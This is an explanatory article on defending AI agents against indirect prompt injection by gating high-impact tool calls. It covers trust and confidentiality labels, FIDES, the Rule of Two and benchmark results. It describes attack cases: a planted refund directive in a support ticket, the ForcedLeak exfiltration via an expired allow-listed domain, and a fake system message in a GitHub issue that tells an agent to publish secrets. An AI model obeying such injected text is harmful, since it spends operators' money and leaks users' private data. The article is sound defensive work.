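# Blocking high-impact tool calls when an AI agent has read untrusted text or text that looks like instructions

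## What is being blocked, and why is the check placed at the tool call?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, such as a search function, a mail client or a payment system, and reading their results. An agent also reads text that strangers have written, such as incoming email, web pages and shared documents, so a stranger can plant an instruction in that text for the agent to carry out. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and the planted instruction is the injected directive. One family of defences uses a policy gate, which is code outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed tool call before it runs. The gate matters most for high-impact calls, which have effects that are hard to undo or that reach outsiders. Examples are payments, deletions, messages and configuration changes.

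### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the tool-calling loop in five steps. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a tool's name plus arguments. The application runs the matching code. It then sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before, and the model either answers or proposes another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, and other software acts on it. Plain code always handles the request before any action happens, and a gate runs at that point.

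The problem begins before the tool call, when the staff member's request and a stranger's email reach the model in the same stream of text. An application stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that the library converts these messages into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with special tokens marking where each role begins. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from executing a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next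 token and have no built-in distinction between data and instruction.

The role markers do have some effect, and developers train models to respect them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this works. They trained small classifiers to recognise from a model's internal activations which role marker surrounded a text, using identical text under every marker to isolate the marker's effect. They then gave the models text written in the style of a user but marked as tool output. In one model, the classifier assigned a probability of 88% to "user" and 9% to "tool output". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In their agent test, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, while a better-disguised attack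 succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. Models can therefore resist injections, but an attacker can lower the probability that they do by disguising the text better.

### A refund that passes every ordinary check

An online shop's support agent, for example, reads help pages written by staff and tickets written by customers. It has three tools: `search_docs` searches the help pages, `reply_to_customer` sends an answer to the ticket's author, and `issue_refund` refunds money on an order. A staff member asks the agent to deal with ticket 5512, in which a customer asks how to descale a coffee machine. Lower down, the ticket contains an injected instruction to refund the €180 the customer paid for the machine. The model reads the ticket and proposes `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=180)`.

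Argument validation checks whether the values in a call are well formed and within limits. The refund call passes because order 7731 exists and belongs to this customer, €180 is no more than the customer paid, and the shop allows automatic refunds up to €200. A tool allow-list checks whether the agent may use the tool. The call passes this check too, because refunds are part of the agent's job. The same call would be right if the machine had arrived broken. It is wrong here because the reason for it came from the ticket's author rather than from anyone at the shop, and neither check has access to that fact.

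Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured this gap in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, using a test environment of 13 tasks and 12 tools. Of 33 attack variants that worked, a tool allow-list would have admitted 27 and simple argument checks 18. Hardened argument checks admitted 6, and a monitor that tied permissions to the particular task admitted 1. That last monitor still missed misuse within the rules, such as a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write, and the refund is misuse of the same kind.

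Allow-lists of destinations have the same weakness. An O'Reilly article describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. An attacker typed instructions into a public sales-enquiry form, and the text was stored in the customer database. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had expired and Noma's researchers had re-registered it for about five dollars.

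Limits on arguments are still useful. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses almost the same example, a support agent that can grant refunds, and recommends fixed limits on refunds because the designer should expect someone to mislead the agent eventually. A €200 ceiling caps the loss on each call, but it cannot distinguish a deserved refund from a fraudulent one.

People also try to stop the directive earlier, when the text arrives, and later sections cover how well that works. The case for a check at the action is that "the injection isn't the breach; the action is", as the O'Reilly article puts it. An attacker can phrase a directive in endlessly many ways, but the support agent has only three tools, and each call arrives as a name with typed arguments that code can inspect. OpenAI describes the attacker as needing both a source, which is a way to influence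 the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Restricting the sink still helps after the attacker has fooled the model.

A check at the tool call does not cover every attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the agent recommend that hotel. The harm is in the agent's answer, so there is no suspicious tool call to block. The check can also approve "run this script" without controlling what the script then does. And if a consequential request reaches the check as free prose, a model has to interpret it, which brings back the weakness the check was meant to remove.

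### Which calls are high impact

How much scrutiny a call deserves depends on whether the operator can reverse it, whether it reaches anyone outside the organisation, and how large a loss it can cause. The following applies these criteria to the shop's tools.

| Tool | Reversible? | Reaches outsiders? | Largest loss per call | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | Nothing to reverse | No | None | Low |
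| `reply_to_customer` | No | Yes, the ticket's author | Depends on what the message reveals or promises | High |
| `issue_refund` | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes | €200 | High |

UT Austin's lecture slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, sort a coding agent's actions by whether they can be undone. Edits to project files can run freely because version control can restore them. Network uploads get the most attention because disclosure can't be undone. Aljumaily and colleagues instead score actions numerically, giving 3 to writing a file, 5 to sending an email, 9 to changing a configuration, and 10 to any transfer of confidential data to the outside.

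Their scale assigns severity by tool and mostly ignores the content of the call, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This matters for `reply_to_customer`, because most replies are harmless instructions about coffee machines, but the same tool could promise a customer €5,000 in compensation. The agent also needs this tool on nearly every ticket, so a gate that treats it exactly like `issue_refund` will halt the support desk.

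### The three refusals

A gate for the support agent can be very short.

```
def gate(call, context, budget):
    if high_impact(call) and context.trust < min_trust[call.tool]:
        return REFUSE      # trust test

    if cost(call) > budget.remaining:
        return REFUSE      # budget test

    if high_impact(call) and matches(context.retrieved_text, PATTERNS):
        return REFUSE      # pattern test

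    budget.remaining -= cost(call)
    return ALLOW
```

In practice `REFUSE` often means "hold this for a person". The tests draw on quite different facts.

| Test | Facts required | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A trust label on the text in the context; a minimum trust level for each tool | The code that fetches each text supplies the label; the operator sets the minimum |
| Budget | The cost of the call; the amount left for the task | The operator sets costs and the starting budget; the gate keeps the running total |
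| Pattern | The retrieved text; a list of phrases typical of injected directives | The operator or a vendor writes the list; the attacker writes the text |

Suppose that text from staff has trust 1, text from customers has trust 0, and the context takes the lowest trust level of anything in it. The shop requires trust 1 for a refund but only 0 for a reply, because its code fixes the recipient as the ticket's author. Once ticket 5512 is in the context, the trust test blocks the €180 refund however the directive is worded. It would also block the refund for a customer whose machine really did arrive broken. With 250 points per ticket and one point per euro, the budget test allows the refund but blocks a second one of the same size. The pattern test blocks the refund only if the attacker happened to use a phrase on the list. Provided the labels are right, the trust and budget tests rely on records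 that the attacker cannot write to, whereas the pattern test relies on text that the attacker wrote.

Both the gate and the problem have a history in computer security. In 1972 James Anderson, in a planning study for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a tamper-resistant mechanism that every access to a protected resource must pass through and that is small enough for people to verify. In 1988 Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that has its own authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. His example was a compiler with permission to write in a system directory. A user gave the name of the billing file in that directory as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

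Like the compiler, the support agent acts with someone else's authority: it can spend the shop's money, and a customer's text specifies whom to pay. David C thinks language models are a worse case than an ordinary confused deputy, because programmers can repair the deputy, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends fixed safeguards on what the system can do. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The trust test is a rough version of this rule.

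*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working gate in this tradition. The gate intercepts tool calls from 14 agent frameworks and returns "allow", "block" or "pending", adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Anderson's demand for complete coverage matters here because a call that bypasses the intercepting software is never checked. AEGIS scans the call's arguments for suspicious patterns, whereas the pseudocode above scans the retrieved text. In the refund case, the arguments are an order number and an amount, so a scan for suspicious phrases would find nothing.

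### How researchers test a gate

The usual test bed is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding a free slot in a calendar, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker's instructions sit inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and not only at the end of a tool's output. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated environment to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as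 the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

The two main measures are attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal, and benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Neither means much alone, because a gate that refuses every call scores 0% on attack success. AgentDojo adds a third measure, utility under attack, which papers define differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the user's task succeeds without adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, counts any run in which the user's task succeeds, even if the attacker's does too.

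AgentDojo versions also differ in size. *SecOPD* used version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases. All 320 additional cases are in the workspace environment, which raises its share of the total from 38% to 59%, so overall averages from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The basic measures of a filter that flags text or calls are recall (the share of injected items it flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). AEGIS, which applies the same idea to tool calls, blocked 48 of 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, for a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The recall figure may overstate how well it handles new attacks, because Yuan and colleagues assembled the test attacks from documented techniques and say the rules may miss new variants. At 10,000 harmless calls a day, even a 1.2% false-positive rate means 120 wrongly held calls.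 If ten attacks arrive on the same day, over nine in ten alarms are false.

AgentDojo leaves out several things that matter for gates. It scores each attack as a success or a failure regardless of the damage, so Aljumaily and colleagues also report harm, defined as the severity of the worst unauthorised action in a run, averaged over runs. In their simulation of a fully compromised model, 23% of attacks got past the task-bound monitor, but mean harm was only 0.69 out of 10 because the attacker could reach only low-severity tools. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo confines each attack to a single session, so it cannot test for a directive that enters an agent's stored memory and takes effect a week later.

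The choice of attack matters most. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that tasks in current benchmarks are mostly static, which lets attackers succeed with ready-made templates and gives defenders a false sense of security. Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add adaptive attackers, who know the defence and revise the attack until it gets through. *AutoDojo* (2026) extends AgentDojo in that direction and cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose strongest attackers had access to the model's weights, large computing resources and full knowledge of the defence. These attackers brought attack success back above 90% against many published defences.

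## How does a rule based on the trust level of retrieved text work?

The result of a trust rule depends only on where the text in the agent's context came from, so rewording an injected directive does not help an attacker. Code attaches a trust label to each text when it arrives and carries the label into everything the agent derives from that text. Before a tool runs, the code compares the resulting label with those the tool accepts. Security researchers call the general technique information-flow control. They also say that untrusted text taints a context, meaning that the whole context counts as untrusted from then on.

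### Labelling each source

A trust label records whether an attacker could have written a text. The code that fetches the text should set this label, because that code handles one source and its developer can find out who can write to it. In the coffee-machine shop, the staff's help pages are trusted, while tickets are untrusted even though they are in the shop's own database.

Oracle's *Security Considerations*, guidance for developers who use its Agent Spec format, lists four reasons for caution about a tool's output. The developer may not control the tool, a language model may generate the output, the output may depend on what end users typed, or the tool may read data that changes over time, such as a searchable database. ForcedLeak fits the third reason, since a stranger had typed the database record that the agent read.

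Different parts of a single tool result can need different trust labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address and that outsiders cannot tamper with some system-generated timestamps. An email's sender address and arrival time may therefore get a higher trust label than its body.

Many agents find text through a retrieval system, which ranks documents by a relevance score. The score measures how well a document matches the query and contains no information about who wrote it. Suppose a staff member asks how to descale a particular coffee machine, and the system scores a customer's ticket about that problem at 0.92 and the shop's general cleaning page at 0.71. A gate that used these scores as trust levels would treat the ticket as more trusted than the shop's own page. An attacker can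 raise a planted text's score by writing about the right subject, and has to, because the agent won't retrieve a text that scores badly.

Claims inside retrieved text can't establish its trust level, because a customer can type "checked by shop staff" at the top of a ticket. The fetching code should therefore record the trust level in a separate field that nothing else can write to, and should base it on which people and programs have write access to the source.

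### The least trusted input decides

By the time the model proposes a call, its context may hold a staff request, three help pages and a ticket. Nobody can reliably tell which of these texts shaped the proposal, so the rule assumes that all of them did. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, it looks like this:

```
T ⊔ T = T        T ⊔ U = U        U ⊔ U = U

label(context) = label(x1) ⊔ label(x2) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(xn)

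allow tool f only if label(context) ⊑ accepts(f)
```

The join, ⊔, combines two labels into the more restrictive one. a ⊑ b means that text labelled a may go wherever text labelled b may go, so T ⊑ U holds and U ⊑ T does not. The shop's `issue_refund` accepts only T, and its `reply_to_customer` accepts U. In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed ordered labels of this kind for tracking information flow.

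An operator who wants more than two levels can use numbers. Each text x gets a trust value t(x) between 0 and 1, and each tool f gets a threshold θ(f):

```
trust(context) = min( t(x1), t(x2), ..., t(xn) )

allow tool f only if trust(context) ≥ θ(f)
```

The two-valued rule is the special case with T = 1 and U = 0. Suppose the shop gives manufacturers' manuals a trust level of 0.6 and adds a tool for editing help pages with a threshold of 0.5. After reading a help page and a manual, the agent can edit help pages but cannot issue refunds. If it then reads a ticket, the minimum trust level drops to 0 and the agent can only send replies.

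Because the gate takes the minimum trust level, extra trusted text never raises the result. If it took the average, nine staff pages at 1 and one malicious ticket at 0 would score 0.9, and adding more harmless text would raise the score further. Taking the minimum also means that only the order of the numbers matters. Changing the manuals from 0.6 to 0.8 alters no decision unless a threshold lies between the two values. A level of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance that a manual is harmless, and an operator could equally well call the levels low, middle and high.

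A numeric trust level doesn't record who wrote a text, which can be useful to know. Costa and colleagues describe a label that is the set of everyone who could have written a text. When texts are combined, the label of the result is the union of their sets. If A, B and C can write to one document and B, C and D can write to another, then any of the four could have contributed to a summary of both. With labels like these, the shop could let a ticket's author influence changes to their own delivery address but not to anyone else's.

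The label also has to carry over to data the agent produces. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, the model's output inherits the combined label of everything the model received. A tool's result inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read, and so does any data the tool may have written. Without the rule for written data, an attacker's directive could lose its untrusted label when the agent saves it. For example, the agent might copy a line from ticket 5512 into a notes file on Monday, and another run on Wednesday would treat the notes as the shop's own text. If the notes keep the ticket's label, Wednesday's run is tainted too.

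### FIDES, a formal version of the rule

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into a system called FIDES, short for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Their formal model splits an agent into a planner and a loop that runs it. The planner takes the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer. The loop carries out the action and passes the result back to the planner as the next message. Every tool call goes through one branch of the loop, so the check is placed there. In the formal model, the loop aborts when a call breaks the policy, but in the experiments the system blocked the call and told the model, so the agent could continue with something else.

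FIDES labels have two parts. Integrity is the trust label described above, and confidentiality records who may read the data. When the agent combines two texts, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later post on putting the idea into products, gives an example with no attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}, so a reply that draws on both has only {Alex}, and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's readers would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it.

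Costa and colleagues define one policy for each part of the label:

```
integrity:        label(call) ⊔ label(arg1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(argn) = T
confidentiality:  readers(channel) ⊆ readers(data)
```

The integrity policy lets a high-impact call run only if nothing untrusted contributed to it. The confidentiality policy lets a call send data through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone on that channel is allowed to read the data.

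The two policies protect against different harms. Under the confidentiality policy alone, an injected instruction can still make the agent delete files or refund €180, since neither action discloses anything. The integrity policy alone permits disclosures as long as the context contains no untrusted text, on the assumption that the user wanted any disclosure that could not have been injected. Information-flow researchers call this robust declassification. Requiring both policies blocks these intentional disclosures too.

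In their experiments, Costa and colleagues set a policy for each tool. Money transfers, password changes, file deletions and hotel bookings needed a trusted call, but the policy did not check the labels of individual arguments. Emails, chat messages and new calendar events could also run in a tainted context if all recipients were already entitled to the content and the message contained no untrusted link. Adding people to an existing event had to pass both tests. Under these policies, a fooled agent could still email colleagues, but only with content they were already allowed to read.

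### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

The test used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, nine more goals than in the benchmark's first version. The injected text came from an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. Costa and colleagues ran every configuration five times, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The percentages below show benign utility.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
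|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no gate | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, gate on | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, gate on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES differs from the ordinary agent in the table mainly because it can hide untrusted text from the main model, which keeps the context clean for longer. Under the gate, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, and the ordinary agent completed 42%. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, the averages were 61% and 44%. Travel is the exception because many of its tasks need only tools that may run in a tainted context. The gate therefore does not reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completes there, while FIDES still depends on the model's skill at handling text it cannot see.

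With its gate switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding text does not explain why none got through with the gate on. Tool Filter, a defence in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start of a task, let through a similar number, 20.

The zero means that no attack broke the policies. With the gate on, AgentDojo's own checker still recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, and 11 against the ordinary agent in the travel environment alone. Costa and colleagues reviewed these by hand and discounted them. In some, the checker had counted a call that the gate had stopped. In others, the agent did something the policy permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The rest changed only the agent's wording, for example by making it praise a particular destination. Someone who considers biased travel advice a successful attack would get a higher count.

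AgentDojo doesn't come with trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. Every injected instruction therefore had the correct label, and a gate that follows the rule was guaranteed to block any forbidden call that came after it. The experiment is good evidence that the rule can be implemented and that agents can still complete a fair number of tasks under it, but it doesn't show how often developers would label sources correctly without a list of the attacks in advance.

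### The issue-triage agent, call by call

Developers can try this with FIDES, which Microsoft released on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site that hosts code for many software projects. Anyone can file a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, on a public project.

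The agent has four tools. `read_issue` fetches an issue, `post_comment` replies to it in public, and `read_file` and `write_file` work on the project's files. An attacker files an issue that looks like a report of a failed build but ends with a fake system message. In that message, the attacker claims a maintainer's authorisation and tells the agent to read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and post its contents as a comment. Suppose the model follows these instructions.

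| Call | What the tool accepts | Context label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Any context | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| `read_file(".env")` | Any context | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| `post_comment` with the secrets | At most public | Unchanged | Refused |
| `write_file`, if the directive had asked for that | Only trusted | Unchanged | Refused |

No code has to find the planted instructions. They arrived in the same tool result as the genuine bug report, so both have the label "untrusted". The gate lets the agent read the secrets, but reading them makes the context private, and it stays private when the model tries to post the public comment. Microsoft's sample configuration responds to a blocked call with an approval request that names the tool and the label that caused the block. By default, the framework blocks the call without requesting approval.

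Microsoft writes that the framework refuses `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope, but the sample code sets only a confidentiality limit for that tool. An agent that has read the malicious issue but no private file can therefore still post any public text that the issue's author dictates, such as a link to a harmful download, under the project's name. A developer can prevent this by making `post_comment` refuse untrusted contexts too, but the agent could then no longer comment on its own on any issue it had read, which was one of its jobs.

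### When a source has no label

Developers using the framework have to label their own data sources, and they will sometimes miss one. Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of how the framework handles a missing label. According to the release post, it treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. In its documentation, Microsoft says such output is untrusted and public by default, and that only single content items without a label are treated as trusted and public. It also describes a fallback in which a tool without a label passes on the combined label of its inputs.

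Suppose the developer of the triage agent adds a tool that reads the project's public discussion forum and forgets to label it. If the default is "trusted", the context stays trusted even after the agent reads a thread containing a planted instruction. If that instruction tells the agent to overwrite the project's build settings, `write_file` runs without a refusal or approval request to alert anybody, because nothing in the context is labeled untrusted. The fallback fails in the same way, because the forum thread would inherit the "trusted" label of the agent's search terms, which came from a trusted context.

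"Untrusted" as the default prevents this, but it does not help if `read_file` is the tool missing a label, because both accounts make unlabelled output public. The contents of `.env` would then count as public, the context would stay within the limit on `post_comment`, and the agent would publish the passwords. To prevent both problems, the default has to be the most restrictive label available, untrusted and private. Developers can set this in the configuration, but the framework will refuse more calls until they have labelled everything. They can also run the framework with enforcement switched off while labels still propagate, to see beforehand what it would block.

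### Labels from GitHub's own tools

Labels are less likely to be forgotten if the source of the text supplies them. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Once a developer turns the feature on, the server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can read these labels when an experimental setting is on. It keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after every tool result and checks it before certain tool calls.

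The setting targets an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025. A stranger files an issue in a public repository, and a developer's agent reads it while also having access to the company's private code. The issue contains instructions to copy private material into a public comment. Once the agent has read both the issue and the private code, its context is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy blocks it from posting publicly. An agent that stays within public repositories, or within private ones, can work without interruption.

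These labels are based on who can read a repository, whereas the trust rule depends on who can write to it. Those are often the same people, but a private repository may contain a bug report that an employee pasted in from a customer's email. GitHub's server would mark that report as trusted, which lets any instruction in it past the rule. The server also marks the main files of many public projects as untrusted, even though only maintainers can change them. This error is less serious because it only makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use.

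Coverage is also incomplete. Microsoft states that Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server and does not yet support other MCP servers. If the agent also has a chat tool from another company, the gate can block a public comment containing a secret, but the agent can still send the same secret through the chat, which the gate does not check. James Anderson's requirement of complete coverage was meant to prevent this.

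For servers that send no labels, Microsoft suggests inferring them from MCP's existing annotations. Output from any tool marked as reaching the open world would count as untrusted, and output from any tool that needs a login would count as private. By that reasoning, the output of a tool that searches a company mailbox would be labelled both untrusted and private without anyone writing a labelling function for it.

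### Two coarser rules, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some developers will find tracking trust labels excessive, and users who connect ready-made tools usually cannot do it. For them, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a rule that requires no labels. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can trick it into fetching the data and sending it out. Willison advises users to avoid this combination entirely. He counts even loading an image or displaying a link as communication, since a web address can carry stolen data.

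Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, a spam message could direct an email assistant to forward the inbox. The developer can remove any one property by having the assistant read only mail from trustworthy senders, run without real data, or wait for a person to check any draft that isn't addressed to a trusted recipient.

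"Change state" makes Meta's rule wider than Willison's, and the shop's refund shows the difference.

| Rule | Basis of the decision | The €180 refund | The `.env` leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | The tools an agent has | Outside the rule, since no data is stolen | Forbidden combination |
| Rule of Two | The properties of a session | Needs supervision if the payment tool counts as a sensitive system | Needs supervision |
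| Trust and confidentiality labels | The text in the context when the call comes | Refused | Refused |

A developer who reads "sensitive" in the middle row as "private" could conclude that the refund agent has only two of the properties and let it run unsupervised. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) criticised a Meta diagram for marking the same combination, untrustworthy input and the power to change state, as safe, because it can do harm without any private data. Meta's text is more careful than the diagram he described. In it, Meta warns that following the rule is not enough, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

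Both rules restrict an agent based on what it could do, even when it reads nothing suspicious. A gate with labels lets the same agent keep all its tools until untrusted text comes in. Meta's Rule of Two partly allows for this by permitting a one-way change during a session. An agent may browse the web first and enter internal systems later, if it then loses the ability to communicate. The rule also still needs some labelling. An assistant that reads only trustworthy senders needs a way to identify them, and for an internal coding agent Meta proposes filtering all data by author.

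### AIRGuard's trust tiers

Labels can also inform a decision without determining it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of known sources and gives each a trust tier. The source categories include user input, company policy, verified code repositories, popular software packages, generated code and unknown web pages. A source may also carry conditions, such as "no network access" or "inspect before running". Text from a reputable source can guide the agent's work with few checks, while text from a doubtful source triggers inspection or stricter handling.

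However, reputation never grants permission. AIRGuard keeps a separate record of who granted authority, to which agent, for which targets and actions, and for how long. Only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can create such a record, and a single step may narrow it but never widen it. Before a sensitive action, the guard also estimates the risk, partly from how necessary the action is for the task. This estimate can make the outcome stricter but cannot authorise an action that the record does not cover. Outcomes range from allowing the call to blocking it, with asking the user or running the call in isolation in between.

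Under this scheme, the agent may read ticket 5512 and still issue a refund if the staff member's task included refunding order 7731. The plain trust rule would block the refund because the ticket is in the context. Qin and colleagues' scheme is more flexible but requires more complicated judgements, and their results show both the benefit and the drawback. They tested it on AgentTrap, which hides attacks in add-on skills and helper files, and on DTAP-150, a set of office and technical tasks carried out through MCP tools.

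| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AIRGuard | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

Qin and colleagues also tested another model, GPT-5.4-mini, on DTAP-150 with the policy in the prompt but not enforced in code. Attack success fell only from 22% to 17%, while the full guard reduced it to 4%. This result favours enforcement outside the model, but it does not show how much the trust tiers contributed because the comparison covers the guard as a whole.

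Across the two GPT models on AgentTrap, 17 attacks still succeeded against AIRGuard, 11 of them because the guard did not identify the decisive action as risky. A plain trust rule does not estimate risk, so it cannot fail in this way. Reputation reflects a source's past behaviour, so if an attacker takes over the account behind a popular package, the package keeps its high tier until somebody notices.

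### What the guarantee covers

Under the plain rule, a tool that requires trust runs only if no text labelled untrusted has entered the context that produced the call. This holds even if the model follows an injected instruction, because the decision depends only on the labels and the tool's setting. It also holds against adaptive attackers, however often they revise their text.

Such an attacker will look for a source with the wrong label instead. If someone steals a staff member's password and plants the refund directive in a help page, the page still has trust 1, and the gate allows the refund. The claim depends on correct labels and on every call passing through the gate. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the claim doesn't cover an attack through a tool description.

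On confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a more limited property called explicit secrecy. If the same sequence of calls runs on two copies of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can see must be identical. The property does not cover what the outsider learns from the choice of calls. If the agent books a crisis meeting only when the secret sales figures are bad, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the figures. A visible refusal can leak information in a similar way. They consider a stricter guarantee impractical because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible write after the agent had read a secret.

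A trusted context also doesn't prevent the model from making mistakes. An agent that has read only staff text can still misread an order number and refund the wrong customer. An attacker can also still exploit any tool that accepts untrusted contexts. At the shop, a customer who fools the model can still get it to promise €5,000 in writing through `reply_to_customer`.

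## What does blocking on low trust cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

The plain trust rule blocks honest refunds as well as fraudulent ones. Suppose a staff member asks the agent to deal with ticket 5513, from a customer whose coffee machine arrived broken. The agent has to read the ticket to learn what is wrong, and the rule then blocks it from calling `issue_refund`. Every refund at the shop starts with a ticket, so the rule prevents the agent from ever issuing one on its own, just as removing the tool would.

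Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this kind of loss on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Benign utility fell from 83.7% without a gate to 33.2% when they enforced the FIDES policies on the same agent, which reads every tool result directly.

### Why taint spreads and never clears

Once a context becomes untrusted, it stays untrusted, because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. A ticket that the agent read at 9 a.m. is still in the model's input at 4 p.m. If the staff member then types "refund order 8120 in full", the gate blocks the refund, even though no customer had any part in the request. Summarising the conversation doesn't help, because the summary is labelled untrusted too.

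The simplest way to reduce wrongful blocks is to start a new context for each task. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reset their tracking at task boundaries, and the share of difficult but harmless cases that their system wrongly blocked fell from 45% to 20%. A reset is safe only if it removes the old text from the model's context along with the old label. It would unblock the refund for order 8120 but not the one for ticket 5513, because the agent has to read that ticket during the task.

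### Hiding the ticket from the model that has the tools

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which splits the agent in two. A planner model has the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. To answer the descaling question in ticket 5512, the two models would work like this:

1. Code fetches the ticket and stores its body in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
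2. The planner asks the quarantined model to answer the customer's question from the ticket and a help page.
3. Code stores the answer in another variable, again without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner calls `reply_to_customer` with the name of that variable, and code inserts the text as it sends the message.

An instruction injected into the ticket can make the quarantined model's answer wrong, but that model has no refund tool to misuse, and the planner's context stays trusted.

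Some tasks require the planner to know what the text says. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how designs handle this differently. Willison's original version lets the planner see restricted answers, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. In CaMeL, which some of AgentDojo's developers published in 2025, the planner writes its plan as code, and the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner open and read a variable, but this taints the context.

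An answer restricted to yes or no carries very little information, but it is still enough to decide a refund. For ticket 5513, the planner asks whether the customer reports a broken machine, the quarantined model answers yes, and the refund goes ahead. Whoever wrote ticket 5512 can get the same yes by lying or by planting a directive aimed at the quarantined model.

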